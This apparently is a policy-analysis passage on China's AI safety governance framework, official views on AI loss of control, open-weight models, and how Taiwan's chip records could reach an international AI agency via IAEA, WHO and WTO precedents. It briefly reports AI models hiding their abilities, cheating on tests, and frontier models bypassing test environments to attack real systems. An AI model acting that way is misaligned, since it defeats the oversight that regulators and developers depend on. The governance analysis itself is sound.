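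Much of the new material concerns agents. OhmyNews compares the recommended controls to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and the operator withdraws an agent's credentials when retiring it. There are also five grades of risk, which industries are to turn into more detailed rules. These measures would help a company control an agent it understands, but would help less with a model that can hide its abilities.

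In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped draft China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. These stages resemble nuclear safeguards, except that Chinese authorities would run the whole system. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technology centre concedes that models' safety guardrails still lack regular professional testing.

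If China closed that gap, it would have officials who knew how to examine an advanced model and could work with foreign inspectors. An international agency could then audit China's oversight system instead of inspecting every laboratory itself, much as Belfield proposed. But the CAC could argue that foreign inspectors had become unnecessary.

For now the framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says it is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. Chinese regulators have wide discretion, so companies have good reason to take such guidance seriously. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

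### Development first or binding limits

The framework calls innovation and development the "first priority" and treats preventing safety risks as the purpose of governance, so people who favor either growth or control can quote it. The order of priorities is clearer in a January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The report proposes building a "safety core" into a "development flywheel", the cycle in which new AI applications encourage further innovation, and values safety because it keeps that cycle going.

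Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, puts more weight on limits in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Weng warns of an AI accident comparable to Chernobyl and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup safeguards. The article shows that someone inside a central Party institution can publish this argument, but a student's article is not Party policy.

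The 2023 rules on generative AI are the clearest evidence that the two priorities have competed. Regulators published a restrictive draft, then a softer final version that gave equal weight to development and safety. Singer and colleagues connect this change to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the pandemic lockdowns. If concern about economic growth led regulators to soften rules that the CAC itself would enforce, it would also be a strong argument against giving a foreign body the power to delay a Chinese model.

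Institutions do not divide neatly into two camps, however. Wei Kai, whose academy wants the flywheel, also signed the Shanghai scientists' call for verifiable red lines. He may see no conflict, because a verified limit on a few very dangerous abilities would leave most of the industry free to grow.

### What officials mean by losing control

Chinese experts also disagree about how seriously to take the idea that AI could escape human control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory takes it very seriously. In a commentary on the CAC's website, he called the second framework's emphasis on human control a "major leap" and said it aimed to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily. Lu Chuanying blamed fears of extinction partly on science fiction, though he wrote before models had shown much of the behaviour the framework describes.

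Most officials seem to fall between them. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and treat a loss of control as serious enough to plan for. Tse told Arab48 that Beijing had concentrated on actual harms to people and society until rapid advances and prominent incidents moved AI safety up the agenda. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said in September 2026 that frontier models bypassing their test environments and attacking real systems called for particular vigilance. This was a specific failure that had already occurred, which is easier to regulate than a hypothetical superintelligence.

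The phrase "loss of control" makes the disagreement hard to measure. In a 2025 glossary, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy found no definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. The center's researchers suggested it could mean either that a system does not work according to the rules or its users' wishes, or that people can no longer direct and manage it. A delivery robot that ignores a command would fit the first sense, and a system that nobody could switch off would fit the second. The May 2026 policy uses the phrase "operational loss of control", which seems closer to the first sense. Diplomats could therefore agree to prevent a loss of control while having different events in mind, and an agency would need a definition before it could test for one.

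### Open models and the choice of forum

The same small circle of experts also differs on open-weight models. In her article on CnAISDA's launch, Fu argued that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but that their transparency helps people find problems. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, her fellow participant in the scientists' dialogues. Yet CnAISDA's founding document, from the same week, called for the means to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models, which nobody can do once a developer has published the weights.

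The 2026 framework's drafters say that outsiders cannot easily audit the safety mechanisms of closed models. They also say that users can remove the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy at once. Both criticisms support inspecting a model before release, but the drafters do not propose this in the passage.

In a July 2026 speech, Xi endorsed "open source and openness", which many people took as support for releasing models. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, an Australian newsletter, cautions that the slogan dates from 2017 and seems to cover sharing more broadly. Alibaba had kept its Qwen 3.7 model closed, but two days after the speech it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The timing suggests that the speech influenced the decision, though Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. Deciding whether to release a model will be harder once a Chinese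 company has one as good at cyberattacks as Mythos. ASPI cites some estimates that this could be as little as four months away.

Chinese officials and experts disagree less about whether to work through the UN or through talks among the leading powers, because Beijing does both. The foreign ministry defends the UN as the main channel. Fu, who spent her career there, urged the great AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. CnAISDA's founding document combines the two approaches, with the UN as the central platform and safety institutes sharing their methods. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who favours talks with Washington, told Arab48 that the two countries were moving towards a similar understanding of the risks. But he thought their rivalry could still block joint safety evaluations and emergency channels, and noted the Chinese fear that others would use security to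 restrict China's development.

### How far public texts reveal the debate

Chinese officials rarely contradict one another in public, and foreigners usually see a text only after the arguments over it have ended. Nobody outside the drafting group knows which of the 26 organisations asked for the passage on deceptive models, or whether any of them objected. The supply-chain section of the same version also lists American-style export controls as a safety risk. Different officials could therefore cite the document to argue for stricter tests or against trusting Washington.

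The framework's call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response closely follows wording used by the Politburo in 2025 and Xi in 2026. This is weak evidence of what the drafters believe, because a standards committee is expected to repeat the leadership's phrases. It mainly shows that the leadership has approved the subject. The new detail about models that cheat on tests is better evidence that the drafters had studied the problem, because they didn't need to include it to echo the leadership.

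Sheehan and Singer sensibly treat the second framework as a guide only to the thinking of technical experts and policy advisers. They write much of the public record on AI safety, while the military and the Ministry of State Security publish far less but could have at least as much say over inspectors. Anyone who relies on published texts will therefore tend to overestimate support for outside oversight.

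Decisions that require officials to give something up are more reliable evidence of their views than warnings. When regulators softened the 2023 rules, they gave up powers they had wanted. If the mandatory agent standard let officials stop a company from releasing a profitable model, that would suggest support for binding oversight, but only by Chinese regulators. The Standard reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, even though those monitors would not have to be foreign.

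## Taiwan and membership of an international AI agency

An AI agency that tracked chips would need records from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced ones. But Beijing regards the island as a province of China and opposes its membership of any organisation open only to states. Searches found no Chinese official or scholar who applies this policy to an AI agency. The best guide to what Beijing would do is therefore its treatment of Taiwan in other international organisations.

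### What the factories' records would show

In a 2024 report, the US Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2022, and South Korea had the rest. The report projected that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032 as factories opened elsewhere. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024. The report's figures include phone processors. Taiwan's share of AI chips alone is probably higher, because TSMC makes the main ones for Nvidia, AMD and Google.

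Chips are easiest to count at the factory, before they pass through dealers and front companies. But the count depends on the yield, the share of chips that work, which manufacturers keep as a trade secret. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 63 of the largest AI chips, so 10,000 wafers could hold about 630,000. If 80% work, the manufacturer has about 504,000 to sell. If it claimed a yield of 72%, it would report about 453,600 and could hide about 50,000, enough to fill half of a 100,000-chip data centre. Inspectors would therefore need the factory's test results as well as its sales figures.

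TSMC's records also have limits, because the company does not always know who will use its chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million chips that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei, which American rules barred it from supplying. The orders came through another firm.

An agency could get some of this information without Taiwan's government. Nvidia knows how many chips it ordered, and data-centre owners know how many they bought. Comparing the two figures would catch careless errors, but catching a designer and a buyer who agreed on the same false number would require an independent count from the factory.

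Beijing would have a reason to want that check, since the records would also show how many chips American companies had received. But it would object to giving Taiwan the status of a state to obtain the records.

### Two readings of Resolution 2758

The dispute over that status centres on a UN General Assembly resolution of 25 October 1971. The government in Taipei, which calls itself the Republic of China, had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 but held China's UN seat until the resolution passed. The China Project's *When the PRC won the ‘China’ seat at the UN* (2020) quotes the main passage, in which the Assembly recognised Beijing's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations". The Assembly also voted to "expel forthwith" the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, from the UN and all related organisations. The resolution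 does not mention Taiwan by name.

Beijing says UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 settled who represents all of China, including Taiwan, at the UN, and left no room for "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan". In its 2022 white paper on Taiwan, it said the island has no ground, reason or right to join the UN or any other organisation only for sovereign states. The UN Secretariat has largely followed this reading, and cited the resolution when it returned Taipei's application for membership in 2007.

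Taiwan's government says UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 decided only who holds China's seat. It argues that the text does not make Taiwan part of the People's Republic or allow Beijing to represent the island's people, which only their elected government can do. Many American politicians agree. The blog Tell Taiwan quotes a statement that the resolution "did not address the issue of representation of Taiwan and its people", wording that matches a bill the US House of Representatives passed in 2023.

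Taipei has the better argument about the wording, but the record of the debate partly supports Beijing. *Political and security questions*, a chapter of the UN's 1971 yearbook, reports that the 17 states that requested the debate described the Republic of China as a myth "fabricated out of a portion of Chinese territory". They plainly assumed that Taiwan belonged to China, though the Assembly did not vote on that assumption.

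If an AI agency were under the UN, votes might matter more than the legal argument. Nearly all UN members have diplomatic relations with Beijing and only about a dozen with Taipei, so Beijing would almost certainly win a vote on Taiwan's admission. An agency with its own treaty could set its own membership rules, but China would presumably have to accept them before joining.

### How the IAEA inspects Taiwan

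Although the IAEA has its own treaty, it followed the UN General Assembly's decision to seat Beijing within weeks. In December 1971 its Board recognised Beijing as the government entitled to represent China, and Taipei lost its place. IAEA inspectors still work in Taiwan.

They can do so because of agreements that Taipei had made before it left. One, which took effect in October 1969, covered a research reactor, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency and the Republic* (1969). The more useful model for chips is a three-way agreement between the IAEA, Taipei and Washington, which the agency published as the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). It covers nuclear goods that the United States supplies to Taiwan and works as follows:

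1. Washington and Taipei jointly tell the IAEA about each transfer, normally within two weeks of its arrival. They give the quantity, the sender and the recipient.
2. Within 30 days, the IAEA either adds the goods to an inventory or explains that it cannot apply safeguards to them.
3. The inventory grows to include any plant that contains listed equipment and any nuclear material that the plant uses or produces.
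4. Inspectors check that nobody uses the listed items for a military purpose. Meanwhile, Washington suspends its own right to inspect them.
5. If the IAEA can no longer do its job, the items leave the inventory and Washington's rights revive. The agency may then give Washington the information it needs to use them.

Taipei's loss of its IAEA seat put the agreements on inspections in Taiwan in doubt. A secret message, the Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (1972), describes how officials kept them going. The IAEA's lawyers considered the agreements valid unless the Board decided otherwise. According to the Romanians, the agency waited until after a Board meeting to circulate the three-way agreement, so that members would not debate inspections in Taiwan, and would then treat a lack of objections as consent. They also believed that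 Washington had pressed for publication. Romania was on good terms with Beijing and relied on second-hand information, so its account of the motives may be unfair.

The IAEA took longer to settle on a name for Taiwan. The UN's *Nota del Secretario General* added a correction to the IAEA's report for 1976 because the report still referred to the "Republic of China". Today the IAEA uses a footnote. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds in a footnote, "And Taiwan, China". The agency explains in another footnote that such wording implies no opinion on any territory's legal status.

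Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, has kept a liaison officer in Austria since 1995. The commission says in *IAEA* that it cooperates in routine and unannounced inspections. Taiwan therefore accepts a kind of visit that Beijing left out of its own Additional Protocol.

Beijing can accept this arrangement because Taipei has no seat or vote and the IAEA treats its relations with the island's authorities as non-governmental. Beijing also benefits, since it does not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons. FDD (2021), an American think tank with hawkish views, lists Taiwan among the places that secretly pursued nuclear weapons despite IAEA safeguards. American pressure finally ended the programme in 1988, so the arrangement relied on Washington's influence as well as on inspectors.

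Much of this could work for chips. The joint notices already list quantities, dates, senders and recipients, much as a chip register would. Washington also claims control over many foreign-made chips whose makers use American technology. A new three-way agreement could cover any factory with American tools, much as the nuclear inventory covers any plant with American equipment. But the register would have to track millions of chips leaving Taiwan for the whole world, which is harder than tracking the fuel for a few reactors.

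The politics would be harder than in 1971. The nuclear arrangement was already in place when Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984, but Beijing would see an AI version before it began and could make its own membership depend on the terms. Signing an agreement would also be difficult because Washington no longer recognises Taipei. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, lets the United States maintain "commercial, cultural, and other relations" with the island's people. Since then, the two sides have signed agreements through unofficial offices, including a nuclear one that took effect in 2014, and they could sign one on chips the same way.

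Beijing might also object to the fifth step. If an AI agency stopped work in Taiwan, the United States could regain its own inspection rights and receive some of the agency's information, while China got nothing. An agreement that sent the same data to both governments, or to neither, would be easier for Beijing to accept.

Taipei would have more bargaining power than in 1971, when it relied on American reactors and fuel, because the United States now depends on Taiwan's chip factories. Taipei might refuse to open them to an agency that employed Chinese officials and described the island as "Taiwan, China", particularly if Taipei had no say in the rules.

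### Guest, observer and member under another name

Other organisations have given Taiwan a more visible place than the IAEA has, at least for a time.

| Body | Taiwan's place | What made it acceptable to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Guest at its 2013 assembly, as "Chinese Taipei" | A single invitation, when relations with Taipei were good |
| World Health Assembly | Observer from 2009 to 2016, as "Chinese Taipei" | An invitation that needed renewing every year |
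| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Member since 2002, as a "separate customs territory" | Rules that admit territories as well as states; China joined first |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | Member since 1991, as "Chinese Taipei" | Members are "economies"; limits on whom Taipei sends |

Taiwan lost its access to the aviation and health meetings because its government stopped accepting the "1992 consensus", under which both sides of the Taiwan Strait belong to one China but may differ about what that means. Both invitations came under President Ma Ying-jeou, whose government accepted the formula. His successor, Tsai Ing-wen, took office in May 2016 and did not accept it. ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its assembly that autumn, and the health assembly has not invited it since 2017.

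An invitation like the one Taiwan received from ICAO would do little to help an AI agency track chips, because it let officials attend a meeting but did not require Taiwan to report anything. Taiwan still follows ICAO's safety standards because its airlines need to fly abroad, which suggests that TSMC might follow an AI agency's rules if its customers could not otherwise buy its chips. But the agency could not let Taiwan's access depend on who won the island's last election, because a gap of several years in the factory records would leave the agency unable to determine how many chips existed.

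The World Health Organization (WHO), which the assembly governs, offers a better model for records. Since 2009 it has had a contact point in Taiwan for reports under the International Health Regulations, and this remained in place after the invitations stopped. An AI agency could receive reports from a technical office in Taipei without admitting Taiwan. The WHO arrangement has not always worked well. Taipei complains that when it asked the WHO about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the WHO did not share the message with other countries. A 2005 agreement between the WHO and Beijing also reportedly gave Beijing a say in the WHO's technical contacts with Taiwan. If inspectors needed Beijing's approval to enter a TSMC factory, Taipei would almost certainly keep them out.

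The WTO is the strongest precedent for Taiwan's membership. Its founding agreement admits any state or separate customs territory that has full control of its external trade, so Taiwan could join without anyone deciding whether it was a state. China joined on 11 December 2001 and Taiwan on 1 January 2002, in the order trade negotiators had settled in 1992. As a member in its own right, Taiwan must report on its trade rules, submit to regular reviews by other members, and answer complaints. Similar wording in an AI treaty could oblige Taiwan directly to keep and disclose chip records.

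WTO reviewers do not search factories, so the treaty would need separate inspection rules. The fisheries commission for the western and central Pacific is a partial precedent. Taiwan takes part separately from China, as a "fishing entity" under the name "Chinese Taipei", and has accepted rules that let other members' inspectors board its vessels on the high seas. Beijing has evidently accepted this arrangement, although inspecting a fishing boat is much less sensitive than inspecting a chip factory.

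APEC membership is much less demanding because members' commitments are voluntary. APEC could be a useful forum for officials from Taiwan, China and the United States to agree on how to count chips, but it could not require anyone to report the number. Taipei also sends an envoy to the leaders' summit instead of its president.

In its 1993 white paper on Taiwan, Beijing called the island's participation in APEC and the Asian Development Bank an ad hoc arrangement that could not be a model for other intergovernmental organisations. Beijing later accepted Taiwan's membership of the WTO, when China had much to gain from joining. An AI agency would probably need to offer China a comparable benefit for Beijing to accept Taiwan's participation.

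### Who may join WAICO

WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai in 2026, would be the most direct evidence of what Beijing wants in an AI body, but it is unclear from public accounts whether Taiwan could join. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an intergovernmental organisation and refers to its founding members as countries. The ministry's summary does not include the treaty's membership clause.

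Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as open to any sovereign state, but they were working from the proposal, before the treaty existed. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, written after the signing, gives nearly the same description but does not quote the treaty. If this description is right, Taiwan could not join under Beijing's view that it is not a sovereign state. A clause admitting "economies" or "customs territories" could allow Taiwan to join, but it would be surprising, since Beijing had no need to accommodate Taiwan in an organisation that does not track chips.

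None of the 37 identified signatories recognises Taipei, so they are unlikely to disagree over Taiwan. The issue could become awkward if one of Taipei's remaining diplomatic partners, such as Paraguay, wanted to join. Beijing would then have to decide whether WAICO was really open to every state.

### Talks that Beijing has suspended over Taiwan

Disputes over Taiwan could also obstruct an agency that had nothing to do with chips, because Beijing sometimes suspends talks with Washington on other subjects in protest over the island. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, China cancelled three military meetings and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change. Climate talks resumed within months, but most of the military contacts took more than a year to restore.

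The case closest to AI came on 17 July 2024, when China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation. It blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had damaged the political atmosphere. The talks had begun only in November 2023, when Sun Xiaobo, who later became the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, led the Chinese side in the first round.

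Beijing has also withheld cooperation over Taiwan in multilateral settings. In 1992 it withdrew from talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council on arms sales to the Middle East, after Washington agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft. In 1999 it vetoed an extension of the UN peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, which had just recognised Taipei. If an AI agency reported violations to the Security Council, Beijing could similarly block action on a complaint from one of Taipei's partners.

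Disputes over Taiwan do not always stop cooperation, however. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, four months after the arms-control talks stopped. In December 2025 Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, and China sanctioned American defence companies, but the two governments still agreed to begin an AI dialogue the following May. Beijing seems to choose which talks to suspend, and it may continue those it finds useful.

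Treaty inspections have been more durable than talks. China is not known to have turned away nuclear or chemical weapons inspectors because of Taiwan, even in August 2022. Beijing can suspend a dialogue with few consequences, whereas refusing a required inspection would break a treaty and encourage other members to do the same. An AI agency would therefore be most at risk during the years of negotiation, when one arms sale or official visit to Taiwan could stop the talks before China had any obligations to keep.
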